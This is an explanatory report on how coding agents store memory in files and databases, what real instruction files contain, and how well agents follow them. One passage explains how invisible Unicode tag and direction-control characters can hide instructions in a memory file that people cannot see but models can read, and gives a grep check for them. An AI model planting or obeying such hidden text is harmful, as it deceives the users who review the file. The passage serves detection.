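An example of something a developer might want a coding agent to remember is "Use pnpm, never npm", which comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*. Both pnpm and npm are programs that install the code libraries a project depends on. Suppose Ruth decides to switch the pool-booking site to pnpm and tells the agent. In a notes file, the result is one line:

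```
- Use pnpm, not npm
```

In a vector store, the record might look like this:

```
id:        412
text:      Use pnpm, not npm
project:   pool-booking
created:   2026-11-18
embedding: [0.021, -0.008, 0.013, ... 1,533 more numbers]
```

A graph store would typically break the sentence into triples, each made up of a thing, a relation and another thing:

```
(pool-booking) -[uses]->   (pnpm)
(pool-booking) -[avoids]-> (npm)
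```

Only the embedding is unreadable. At four bytes per number it takes about 6 KB, compared with 17 bytes for the sentence, and nobody could tell from it that the record is about installing libraries. But the program needs the embedding only for searching, and the model receives text. Even with a graph store, the *IFCMemoryBench* software turned the records into text before passing them to the agent. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) describes an experiment that loaded the same written lessons into a Markdown file, a vector store and a graph store, so the choice of store doesn't have to determine what the agent records.

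The triples leave out whether Ruth's preference is a strict rule or a habit, and that she wants one program to replace the other. A designer can add fields for the source and the original sentence, but has to plan for them. *Agent memory as a file format* criticises graphs and lists of "distilled facts" for separating information from its context. The article proposes Markdown pages of up to about 8 KB, with a derived index in SQLite, a small database that runs from a single file. The criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to terse notes files, since "Use pnpm, not npm" has no more context in MEMORY.md than in record 412.

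Files have a clearer advantage when it comes to reaching the text. Ruth can open MEMORY.md in any editor, although she has to know where it is. Claude Code keeps it inside a folder whose name starts with a dot, which many file managers hide, and Daniel can't open it from his computer at all. If the vector store is an SQLite database on Ruth's disk, she needs a program that can read it and a query like this one:

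```
SELECT text FROM memories WHERE text LIKE '%pnpm%';
```

That is a small obstacle for a developer, but someone who doesn't know how to write queries, or whose records are on a company's server, can't read the text unless the product provides a viewer.

A clear record can also misrepresent the user. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors instead of by celebrities. The user didn't respond to the suggestion and asked when their passport would expire. LangMem, a memory tool for agents, then recorded the suggestion as the user's preference. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants, found that some systems remember only what the user said, while others also remember what the system concluded about the user. One of the assistants, GAIA, excludes its own claims from the evidence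 so that it doesn't treat its guesses as facts about the person. A file doesn't prevent this kind of error unless the harness or the agent follows a similar rule, but it makes the false entry easier to find and delete.

### Which records a search will return

Even if Ruth finds record 412, she doesn't know whether the agent will receive it. A vector search returns only the *k* records closest to the query *q*, so the pnpm record *p* reaches the agent only if fewer than *k* others are closer:

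$$\#\{\,i \neq p : \cos(q, m_i) > \cos(q, m_p)\,\} < k$$

Suppose *k* is 5 and Ruth asks the agent to add a date picker to the booking page. The pnpm record has a similarity of 0.58 to her request, and three other records score higher, so the agent receives it. The next day the agent saves three notes about date pickers, each with a similarity of about 0.7. Six records now outrank the pnpm record, so the same request no longer retrieves it. Nobody has edited or deleted the record, and Ruth would find nothing wrong if she looked at it.

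*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* describes a similar failure. An assistant had suggested handling future return requests within 30 days without checking with the user. A-Mem, another memory system, stored both the suggestion and the user's response. When the user later asked about returning four scarves, A-Mem's top five results included neither. A person checking the store would have found the full exchange and could easily have assumed the agent had it too.

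In a graph store, the result depends on where the search starts and which links it follows. A search that begins at "date picker" may never reach "pnpm" if nobody has linked the date picker to the project.

Liao (2026), who develops a rival tool based on Markdown documents, calls vector stores unauditable in *Agents Don't Need Memory. They Need Documentation* because a user can't tell which memories exist, which are out of date, which the agent has never retrieved, and which are wrong. The complaint is partly overstated. A query can list every record and its date. Finding records that the agent has never retrieved requires a log, but Markdown files need one too, because they don't record when the agent last read them. A person has to know the facts to recognise wrong entries in any format.

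Files also lose much of their advantage once the agent has to choose among them. If the pnpm line is in a topic file, Ruth can't be sure that the agent will open it. A database can be as predictable as a file if the harness loads all of it. Ruth needs to find out whether the agent gets everything or a selection, which she can't tell from the storage format alone.

### What a memory file doesn't show

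A person who opens a file sees its whole text, but the agent may receive only part of it, because harnesses limit how much they load and some remove comments. The agent may also receive much more text from other files. Ruth's MEMORY.md now has the line about pnpm, but the project's AGENTS.md still has the instruction to install dependencies with `npm install`. Each file makes sense on its own, so Ruth will notice the contradiction only if she opens both.

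Session transcripts are another source. They contain what Ruth and the agent said, including details missing from the notes. Some products let the agent search them, but checking them by hand is slow. *AgentGUI* (2026) describes a test in which eight people looked up facts about what an agent had done. They took an average of 145 seconds per question with an existing viewer and 90 seconds with one designed for the purpose. At the faster rate, answering 20 questions about past sessions would take half an hour.

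A file can also contain characters that a person can't see. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some with no visible shape. A few have everyday uses, such as the zero-width joiner, which combines several emoji into one. Another set, called tag characters, duplicates the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation. Each tag character's number is 917,504 higher than that of the character it duplicates. Most editors display nothing for tag characters, but they remain in the file, the harness may send them to the model, and some models can read them as the characters they duplicate. Other control characters change the order in which text appears on screen, so that a line looks different from what the model receives.

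File size can give hidden text away. "Use pnpm, not npm" takes up 17 bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text files. Each tag character takes four, so a hidden instruction of 20 characters would bring the line to 97 bytes without changing how it looks. On Linux, this command lists every line that contains anything outside the basic Latin set:

```
grep -nP '[^\x00-\x7F]' MEMORY.md
```

It also flags harmless characters such as "£" and "é", so someone still has to review the results. Invisible characters can get into a file by accident when a person copies text from a web page, or someone can plant them deliberately. Database records and hosted memory pages can contain them too, and their users may have no way to run such a check.

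The most common limit is probably length. Before designing their system, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who regularly used coding agents. Eleven rarely read their growing instruction files in full and couldn't confirm which rules the agent followed. One opened the list of memories that Codex had written and found over a thousand lines, many of them details of how it had carried out old tasks. In a later trial, one developer's Markdown memory file had more than 2,000 lines. If a line averages 15 words, that is 30,000 words, or about two hours of reading. *Agent memory as a file format* advises users to add pages liberally, on the grounds that a search won't return the irrelevant ones. That may work well for the agent, but the user will never read most of the pages, even though she can open any of them.

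A file or a memory page also shows only the current state. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), an audit of AI companions, points out that users who can see a memory store see its contents at one moment, but not what the system has discarded or reinforced. Deleted information can also remain in the system. According to *A Life of Its Own*, the assistant Leon marks deleted records but erases them only after a retention period. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion must remain meaningful after content has moved into a skill or a model's parameters. If Ruth deletes the pnpm line after the agent has copied it into a skill for setting up new projects, the preference can still affect what the agent does.

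### The memory pages of hosted assistants

Users of hosted assistants depend on the provider to show them what is stored. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, lists several sources of information: past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files, and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI describes the memory summary on the settings page as a "high-level view" that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources the page doesn't display individually.

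Correcting ChatGPT's memory takes more care than editing a file. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat may not delete a saved memory that came from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory and its source to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to remove the information from anywhere else it appears, including the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

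ChatGPT's memory used to be easier to check. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* describes the earlier version as a list of notes, mostly things that users had explicitly asked it to remember. The new system, called Dreaming, combines information from past conversations and revises it over time. In OpenAI's example, "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. This prevents one kind of outdated entry, but the text a user checked last month may have changed since. On OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user explains that the old list had served as a "lightweight configuration layer", in effect an instruction file. OpenAI still lets some users switch back to the list.

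In August 2026, Anthropic told users in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* that they could see everything Claude remembers, arranged by topic, and edit or delete any of it. Claude can also search a user's past conversations, which Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes as a separate feature, so old information can reach a new chat without being in the topics. Gemini has a similar division. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can type in what they want Gemini to remember, and Gemini can also refer to earlier chats.

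### Testing what a line does

The most direct way to find out what a piece of memory does is to remove it and see what changes. *Is this machine playing?* reports such experiments on agents that had spent 30 hours exploring a simulated island and writing notes about it. One agent had recorded that throwing a rock hard enough produces extra building blocks. After the researchers erased every mention of this from its files, it built an average of two towers in an hour, down from six, and its scores on three other tasks didn't change. Another agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed that note.

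A third deletion had one effect that would have been hard to predict from the text. The researchers removed a note about jumping before throwing a block. As one might expect, the agent then took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto a high peak. But it also got more objects onto the peak in a separate task, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and putting them down. This is strong evidence that lines in a memory file can cause specific behaviour. However, testing this one deletion took 40 hours of agent time, because the researchers compared the edited and original agents over five one-hour runs on each of four tasks.

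Ruth can run a simpler version. She can ask the agent to install a new library in a fresh session, see whether it uses pnpm, then delete the line from her notes and try again in another session. She needs the second run because, if the project already contains a file that pnpm created, the agent may choose pnpm because of that file, and the line may have had no effect.

Products can also report which memories the agent used. ChatGPT sometimes lists sources below a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Before each turn, MemoSync, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, lists the memories it is about to give the agent, and the agent cites them as it works. Afterwards, a separate branch of the conversation checks whether the agent followed each one. In one of the researchers' examples, the rule is to store prices as whole cents, but the agent enters 12.5 for a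 $12.50 order. The check marks the rule as violated and links to the violation. The check relies on a language model's judgement, so it can be wrong, but it gives the user something specific to inspect.

### How people read and correct memories in practice

Many people who use an assistant's memory don't know how it works. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, with ChatGPT's memory as the main example. Some thought that memory lasted only as long as one conversation, a belief that would give them no reason to look for a page where they could correct it. Others believed that their chats were used to train the model. Still others believed that the model picked out and summarised important points, which is closer to how such systems work. Many admitted that they didn't know, including an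 AI researcher who had never used the feature.

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, and most reacted negatively when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them. One reason may be that, as *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found, the system has far more influence than the user over what gets saved. People also want different kinds of control. Among the users of AI companions interviewed for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while another wanted an editable store in which to mark entries as wrong or outdated. A plain file provides the editable store but does not make the companion ask first.

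The *MemoSync* experiment comes closest to comparing files with databases. Zhang and colleagues had 132 people build two rental websites with a coding agent over four sessions. One group shared an editable MEMORY.md with the agent. For a second group, the agent stored memories in an SQLite database and updated them by itself. People in this group saw a model-written summary and could ask for changes in conversation, but couldn't edit entries directly. The third group used MemoSync.

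| | MEMORY.md | SQLite with a summary | MemoSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew what the agent had stored | 76.2% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| Stored content matched what they wanted | 66.2% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| Error in judging whether the agent had applied a memory (on a scale of 1 to 5) | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Task score | 51.1% | 47.7% | 59.8% |
| Times they checked memory | 8.7 | 7.3 | 70.3 |

The people with the file could read every word the agent had stored, yet they had the least accurate idea of its contents. A short summary seems to have helped people keep track of the memory better than the longer file did. The file group was also no better than the database group at judging which memories the agent had applied, and on average they changed the memory less than once in four sessions. Their task scores were higher than the database group's, perhaps because the file kept details that the agent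 could reuse, whereas the database was limited to 50 entries.

The knowledge scores reflect participants' confidence in the agent's memory as well as their knowledge of what it contained. After each session, participants saw every stored item and rated how completely they thought the agent remembered it. The agent had stored every item in full, so anyone who always gave the top rating would have scored 100%. The scores also don't show whether participants could have recalled the items unprompted.

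None of these studies compares files and databases as ways of storing the same memory. In the *MemoSync* experiment, the two groups differed in what they saw, how they could make changes and how much the agent could store. The harness also loaded every active memory for both groups, so the experiment did not test the main difficulty with databases, which is predicting what a search will return. A proper test would give both groups the same records and the same selection of them in each session, and vary only whether people opened a file or used a database viewer.

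Nine developers also used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. While one wrote part of a paper, the agent kept working and the system flagged a memory it hadn't followed. The developer would previously have missed this. But several participants wanted fewer confirmation requests, especially when their instructions were simple or they had already stated a preference clearly.

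## How well files store and return information compared with databases

Experiments from 2026 show that keeping memory in Markdown files rather than in a database does not generally make an agent worse at its work. Accuracy depended more on what the agent wrote down and whether it could retrieve the original wording than on the storage format. In one study, the ranking of files and databases changed with the model. Costs varied much more than accuracy did.

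### Solving new problems

*GitOfThoughts*, from June 2026, is the most controlled comparison of storage formats. It tests a Markdown file, a vector store, a graph store and a git repository, with no memory as a control. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through a set of study problems and wrote one general lesson from each, leaving out the answer. The researchers loaded the same lessons into all four stores, then gave the model new problems along with the lessons each store returned.

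The first round used 40 graduate-level science questions and 40 mathematics problems. The model got 62.5% of the science questions right with the vector store, compared with 52.5% without memory. Its science score with Markdown was the same as without memory, and it got one fewer question right with either the graph or the git store. In mathematics, it scored slightly lower with each of the four stores than without memory. Each question was worth 2.5 percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

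The researchers then built three of the stores into a fuller agent that could use tools, and tested it on science questions again. The agent scored 72.5% with git and 57.5% without memory, a difference of six questions out of 40. When they repeated the test with 98 questions, git's lead shrank to one question, and Markdown went from the lowest score of any condition to the highest. The first run alone would have made git look much more helpful than the larger test did, so small memory benchmarks deserve some suspicion.

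The largest test used 500 mathematics problems and another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The stores contained 2,000 worked solutions instead of lessons, and each store returned the three solutions that best matched the new problem. This test did not include a graph store.

| Memory | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 66.6% |
| Markdown, searched by words | 334 | 66.8% |
| Vector store | 341 | 68.2% |
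| Git, searched by words | 329 | 65.8% |

Again, no store made a significant difference. Asking the model five times without any memory and taking its most common answer raised accuracy significantly, to 70.0%.

Memory did help when it contained almost the same problem. The researchers gave the models one worked example for each of 200 hard problems and varied how closely it resembled the question. A reworded version of the question, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, raised one model's accuracy by 13.5 percentage points and a 32-billion-parameter model's by 22.5 points. An example that used the right method with different numbers (similarity 0.72) improved neither model's accuracy. The researchers place the similarity threshold for improvement at about 0.8 and conclude that the models were looking up answers rather than learning the methods.

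These results are good evidence that the format matters little when the content is the same. They are weaker evidence about what a notes file usually contains. A model can solve a mathematics problem without having seen a similar one, but Ruth's agent can't work out from general knowledge that she wants prices stored in pence. The models were also small, and the researchers leave open whether a leading model with fuller records could transfer a method.

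Results on coding tasks are also discouraging for memory systems in general. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) cites VibeMemBench, a benchmark in which 11 of 12 combinations of a coding model and a memory system did no better than the model alone. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes a test of 29 memory systems on 150 tasks from the histories of real software projects. One of the stronger systems, causal-memory, completed 79 tasks, while Infini Memory, which keeps memories in topic documents, completed 76. The three-task gap is too small to show that either design is better.

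### Recalling facts from earlier conversations

The 143 tasks in *IFCMemoryBench*, from July 2026, are closer to what people expect a notes file to handle. In each task, project facts are scattered across about 28 earlier sessions, and the agent must answer a question that requires both those facts and data from a digital building model. For example, it may have to calculate a material's carbon footprint using an emission factor the user once mentioned in passing.

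Every test used Grok-4.3, and only the memory changed. The vector store followed Mem0's design, and the graph store used Graphiti, the software behind Zep. Two Markdown memories were written by an agent and loaded in full. Only one had citations, which were labels such as S003-M02 that linked facts to the original messages in an archive the agent could open.

| Memory | Correct when built from user messages and the agent's final answers | Correct when built from user messages only |
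|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Markdown without citations | 17.6% | – |
| Graph store | 21.0% | 42.7% |
| Markdown with citations | 24.5% | 54.4% |
| Vector store | 32.4% | 52.4% |

The left-hand column shows the more realistic test, because in real use no one knows in advance which messages will contain lasting facts. The vector store did best on this test. Its lead over Markdown with citations may be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap, but it was clearly better than Markdown without citations.

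Citations seem to have improved the content of the notes. Notes with citations contained the key facts in 43.4% of tasks, compared with 24.6% for notes without them, although both used the same file format and the harness loaded both in full. Having to name a source may have led the writing agent to record complete, separate facts instead of a general summary.

In the right-hand column, cited Markdown scored slightly higher than the vector store. Scores in this column are higher partly because the researchers placed the hidden facts only in user messages, so everything else was a distraction. Agent-written notes still had a practical weakness. When the writing agent also had to read every tool call and its output, about 167,000 tokens per task, it often wrote no memory file, and accuracy fell to 16.5%.

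The ranking also depended on the model that used the memory. When the researchers replaced Grok with Gemini 3.5 Flash and left the stored memories unchanged, the Markdown notes overtook the vector store. Gemini made 8.1 queries per task to the vector store, compared with Grok's 1.7. But Markdown gained more from the switch, apparently because Gemini already had the whole file and could check the citations. A team choosing between a file and a database should therefore test both with its own model.

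None of these memories was close to adequate, because each format lost a large share of what the user had said. When the researchers skipped the memory system and put every earlier user message in the context window, the agent answered 83.2% of the questions correctly.

*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, from November 2026, reports better results for files. It compares its own SoMem, the system with source records, topic documents and a small Core file, with six other memory systems and with giving the model the full conversation history. GPT-6 Luna built each memory and answered the questions.

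| Benchmark | SoMem | Mem0 | Best of the six | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, 1,540 questions | 88.96% | 80.32% | 86.30% (E-mem) | 84.22% |
| BEAM-100K, 400 questions, with partial credit | 54.02% | 49.00% | 50.51% (A-Mem) | 50.92% |
| LongMemEval-S, 500 questions | 76.50% | 72.80% | 74.50% (LightMem) | 65.80% |

This is good evidence that a memory made of Markdown documents can compete with specialised stores. It is weaker evidence for the Markdown format itself, because SoMem also lets the agent search repeatedly, by words or by embeddings, and open the original messages. Those messages contributed more than the topic documents in which the agent summarises them. SoMem's LoCoMo score fell to 80.32% without access to the messages and to 86.04% without the topic documents. Removing the Core file did not change the overall score, but LoCoMo has few questions about the standing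 preferences that Core is meant to hold.

### Searching the original text

Other experiments also support keeping the original wording. In *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 12 memory systems on 11 datasets and found that none was best at everything. None of the 12 keeps its memory in Markdown files, but one of the experiments applies to any format. They gave the LightMem system either the user's exact words or a model's summary of each session. On LoCoMo, answers based on the exact words scored 38.9 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, compared with 15.6 for answers based on summaries.

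Simple search over a saved history can also beat a purpose-built memory. The questions in *MemDerive* (2026) require an agent to work out the current state of something from a series of events, such as how many lanes are open after a dozen closures and reopenings. Four memory systems answered between 30.41% and 48.30% of these questions correctly. BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight, reached 58.28% over the raw history. An agent that saves facts one at a time can easily miss one when an answer depends on many events. The memory systems were correct 73% to 93% of the time when the answer depended on one event, but only 15% to 27% when it depended on ten or more.

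*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes an agent that works without an index. The agent drops old text from its context window but keeps the full record on disk, which it searches with grep, the standard Unix text-search command. In five test settings, no other method the researchers tried was both cheaper and more accurate. On one benchmark, the agent used 29% as many tokens as MemGPT. Its worst result was on a continuous stream of events, where it ran about 19 searches per task and used 2.3 times as many tokens as a rival method for a small gain in accuracy.

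For someone with a coding agent, old session transcripts may therefore be worth keeping for longer than Claude Code's default of 30 days.

### Time, tokens and money

Reading and writing the stores takes very little time. *GitOfThoughts* gives these measurements for a memory of 40 lessons:

| Store | Time per write | Time per read | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 0.51 ms | under 0.01 ms | 69 KB |
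| Graph | 0.14 ms | 0.35 ms | 184 KB |
| Git | 15.4 ms | 48.0 ms | 191 KB |
| Vector | 30.4 ms | 20.3 ms | 656 KB |

A call to a language model often takes seconds, so a user would not notice even the slowest of these. But forty lessons is a small collection, and a program that reads a whole file takes longer as the file grows. An index lets the program skip most of the text.

English text averages roughly four bytes per token, so the 25 KB of MEMORY.md that Claude Code loads takes up about 6,000 tokens, which is 3% of a 200,000-token context window and less than 1% of a million-token window. At this size, searching the file instead of loading all of it saves little and could miss the relevant line. A 2.5 MB folder would take up about 600,000 tokens, and loading it for every session would be expensive even if it fitted.

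Having a model maintain and search memory can cost far more than storing it. On LoCoMo, SoMem cost $229.73 and Mem0 cost $6.75. About half of SoMem's cost was for building the documents, and the rest was for answering questions, at around seven cents each. SoMem answered 133 more questions correctly than Mem0, at an additional cost of about $1.68 per extra correct answer. Discounts for text that the model provider had already processed would reduce SoMem's total to $96.33. In tests with two other models, SoMem took about 20 seconds per answer. This cost and delay might be acceptable for a question about a legal contract, but few people would accept them for a reminder of which package manager they use.

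Databases can be slow for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues measured average time per question, including a share of the time spent building the memory. The graph systems Zep and Cognee took 155 and 117 seconds. LightMem took under four seconds, but its combined quality score was 48 out of 100, compared with more than 84 for both graph systems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences in time largely to how much of the memory a system reorganises after each write. By that reasoning, appending a line to a notes file should take much less time than having a model reorganise the whole folder every night.

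### Files with a derived index

A hybrid design keeps the files as the authoritative copy and builds a search index from them. *ToFu* (2026) describes an agent for researchers that stores each memory as a Markdown record with a name, description and tags. The model starts with only a notice that memories are available, then searches them with BM25 and opens the records it selects. ToFu uses word search because technical notes are full of exact terms, such as library names and error messages, and because it avoids the delay and expense of embeddings.

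Word search can still miss a note that is phrased differently from the query, so SoMem gives the agent both word search and embedding search over its documents. *Mi-Memory* (2026) proposes moving an assistant's memory into Markdown and git when privacy or offline use requires it, but describes its evidence as showing only that the move is feasible.

An index creates extra work whenever a person edits a file by hand. Suppose the pool-booking team goes back to npm and Ruth deletes "Use pnpm, not npm" from her notes. The agent's search could keep returning the deleted line until a program has updated the index:

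1. The program detects the change. The safest way is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's text, and compare it with the one saved last time. Checking the file's date is quicker but less reliable, because restoring a backup can also restore an old date.
2. It splits the file into passages again and works out which are new, changed or missing.
3. It deletes the index entries for passages that have changed or disappeared.
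4. It adds entries for the new text. A word index needs only the words, while a vector index needs a new embedding for each passage.
5. It rebuilds anything it had calculated from the old passages, such as a list of links or a timeline.
6. It saves the new hash.

Skipping the third step would do the most damage, because the agent would keep using a rule that Ruth thinks she has removed. A harness can protect against this by using the index only to locate a passage and then reading the current text from the file. An outdated index might still miss a new line, but it could no longer return a deleted one. If the developers switch to another embedding model, the program has to rebuild the whole vector index, since the numbers from two models aren't comparable.

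SoMem does much of this automatically after the agent edits a document. Its software checks that every citation and link still works, repairs links to text that has moved, and rebuilds its timeline, link index and list of recent entries. If an edit fails the checks, the previous version stays in place. The researchers tested this only with the agent's edits. A person using an ordinary text editor could delete a footnote without realising that it linked a statement to its evidence, so a product based on this design would need to check hand edits too.

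A small file needs none of this machinery. The harness in *IFCMemoryBench* rereads memory.md from disk at every step, so the agent would see any manual correction at its next step.

### Facts that have changed

A model can receive the current fact and still answer wrongly if the search also returns an outdated one. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this with 74 questions about facts that had changed. Given the current statement without the obsolete one, Qwen2.5 answered all 74 correctly. Given both, it answered 33 correctly and gave the outdated answer to the other 41. Qwen3, a newer model, got 65 right with both statements. The two conditions supplied the same amount of text, so prompt length didn't cause the errors. Finding the current statement more reliably would not have prevented them either, because it was already in the prompt. All the questions came from one history, so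 the exact rates are uncertain.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found similar behaviour in agents that use tools. When a search returned both old and new values, the agent sometimes averaged them, asked the user or chose the old one. The paper recommends a memory that overwrites the old value for facts that change, such as addresses, settings and schedules. Replaying the full history was usually accurate but used 2.7 times as many tokens.

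Databases don't necessarily overwrite old facts. Mem0 used to update conflicting facts, but *StaleBench* (2026) reports that a later release lacked the step that decides between old and new ones. The paper therefore calls for comparisons of memory systems to state which version of each system they test. A system that does make updates has to find the old entry first. In one of the benchmark's tests, a reader answered 98.0% of questions correctly when each new statement gave the full name of its subject. When the statements used short names, the update step often failed to find the old entry, and accuracy fell to 81.3%.

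Published scores on questions about updated facts can't be compared across papers. On LongMemEval's knowledge-update questions, Zhou and colleagues report 15.6% for Mem0 and 44.4% for Zep, the highest score. In the SoMem study, Mem0 scored 91.03% on questions of the same type and SoMem scored 77.56%. The two studies used different models, and one counted matching words while the other had a model judge the answers. Mem0 and SoMem can be compared fairly within the SoMem study, and the gap between them suggests that updating is a weakness of documents that an agent organises for itself.

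Agents don't always replace outdated lines in simpler notes files either. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) finds that the notes agents kept while solving puzzle games only ever grew. In one game, the agent correctly described how the player's piece worked, then added an incorrect description 65 lines further down. It didn't mark either description to show that it had changed its mind. The agent could still settle such questions by checking a separate log of the game.

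This example also shows the danger of overwriting, because the first description was correct and would have been lost. *AMBER* (2026) provides some evidence for keeping old entries. It compared web agents that added to their memory with agents that rewrote it. After a website rejected an action, agents that rewrote their memory repeated the action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that added to theirs. Rewritten memory had often lost the error message within a few steps.

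These findings are compatible if the memory keeps old information but marks it clearly as old. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared two ways of doing this. Written as history within ordinary prose, the facts led to 79 correct answers out of 81. Stored as dated links in a graph, they led to 72, because the graph also returned old values to the model. In Ruth's notes, the first approach might look like this:

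```
- Store prices in pence (in pounds until 18 November 2026)
```

The line gives the current rule first and then the old value, so the agent can still make sense of an invoice from October. If the old value no longer matters, Ruth can delete it from the file and leave it in the git history.

### Choosing by size and task

No study has tested Markdown memories of increasing size to find the point at which a database performs better. The sizes below are therefore rough judgements based on loading limits, token costs and the experiments above.

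| What the agent has to remember | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Rules and preferences that apply to most sessions, up to about 200 short lines | One file, loaded in full |
| Technical notes on many subjects, from tens of KB to a few MB | Topic files with word search |
| Months of conversations, or questions likely to use different words from the notes | Original transcripts, with a derived index for both word and embedding search |
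| Many records that the agent has to count, filter or put in date order | A relational database |

The first arrangement is enough for most individual coding projects. If the file gets too long, moving detail into topic files is a better first step than installing a vector store. Rules the agent always needs should stay in the file that loads at the start, because any search can miss them.

Embedding search is worthwhile when people's questions use words that don't appear in the notes. The index should point back to the original text, because summaries repeatedly lost details that agents later needed.

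Relational databases suit questions that depend on many exact records. Ruth's agent can keep a note that closed lanes must not be booked, but the closures belong in a table that lists each one's lane, start date and end date. The agent can then query the table for the lanes open on 12 January instead of gathering the answer from a dozen notes.

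## What people write in instruction files and how far agents follow them

An editable memory file gives its owner control only if an edit changes what the agent does, and experiments from 2026 suggest that edits often do. Agents usually run the commands an instruction file names and usually follow simple rules, though seldom every time. The files have had little measurable effect on how many tasks agents complete, and in the largest experiment on task success they made the work about a fifth more expensive.

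### What real instruction files contain

Researchers collect instruction files from public GitHub repositories. Their estimates of the share of projects with such a file range from 5% to 26%, depending on which projects they sampled and when.

The low estimate comes from *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, for which Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2025) searched 10,000 repositories and found instruction files in 466. Their sample was unusual because it took the top 10,000 repositories in a ranking by popularity and maturity, and every project dated from before 2024, well before AGENTS.md became a shared format. For *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked all 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks) in 13 programming languages and found that 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in their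 main folder.

Growth probably explains most of the gap. In Zarzycki's sample, only 1,295 repositories, or 5.7%, had their first surviving file by the end of 2025. *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026), which used a lower minimum of 10 stars, found instruction files in 24.5% of 40,901 software projects in November 2026, close to Zarzycki's overall figure.

*Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that public counts miss some instruction files because projects sometimes tell git to ignore them. But a file on GitHub doesn't prove that anyone on the project still uses an agent.

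Most instruction files are fairly short. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,303 files from repositories where agents had already contributed code. The median AGENTS.md had about 336 words and the median CLAUDE.md had 485. Zarzycki combined the two files where a project had both and got a median of 818 words, or about three minutes' reading. One project in ten had more than 3,010 words.

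To find out what the files cover, Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled 332 of them by hand:

| Subject | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Testing | 75.9% |
| Code style and other implementation details | 70.8% |
| Architecture | 68.1% |
| Development process, such as how to use git | 65.1% |
| Building and running the program | 63.0% |
| Security | 14.8% |
| Performance | 14.5% |
| User interface | 8.7% |

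Security may have become more common since then. Zarzycki estimates that about 28% of files now cover it, but the two samples differ too much to establish a trend. The estimate for performance is still about 15%.

Zarzycki also had language models split the files into 341,852 statements. On average, just over half of a project's statements were rules, and the rest were descriptions or references, such as lists of commands. The most common specific rule, found in about half of the projects, was to check the work before declaring it finished. The counts by subject are rough because the models and a human reviewer agreed on a statement's general subject less than half the time in most comparisons.

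Mohsenimofidi and colleagues identified five styles of instruction. The rule about UTC in Ruth and Daniel's AGENTS.md could take any of them:

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | The site stores all times in UTC. |
| Command | Store all times in UTC. |
| Prohibition | Never store a local time. |
| Explanation | Store all times in UTC, because the clocks change twice a year. |
| Condition | If you display a time, convert it to local time first. |

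In Zarzycki's sample, 74.0% of instructions gave no reason. Nobody has yet shown whether reasons make agents more likely to comply, but they help people. If Ruth doesn't record why she added a rule, Daniel can't easily tell when it no longer applies.

Projects also disagree about whether agents should disclose AI use. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid the agent to credit an AI tool and 3.5% require it to. For descriptions of proposed changes, more files require disclosure (5.7%) than forbid it (1.9%).

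Developers keep editing these files. In October 2026, Zarzycki found that 81.8% of projects had edited their instructions after creating them. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found that half of the 155 AGENTS.md files they studied had never changed, but many of those files were probably just weeks old, because OpenAI had released the format only in August 2025.

AI tools sometimes write the first draft. In Baltes and colleagues' data, 23.8% of the files first appeared in commits that credited an AI tool, and the true share is probably higher because some tools leave no credit.

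### How often agents follow a rule

Experiments on instruction files measure three outcomes: whether the agent does what the file asks (adherence), whether the finished code passes its tests (success), and how much money, time or tokens the agent uses (resource use). A file can change any one of these without changing the other two.

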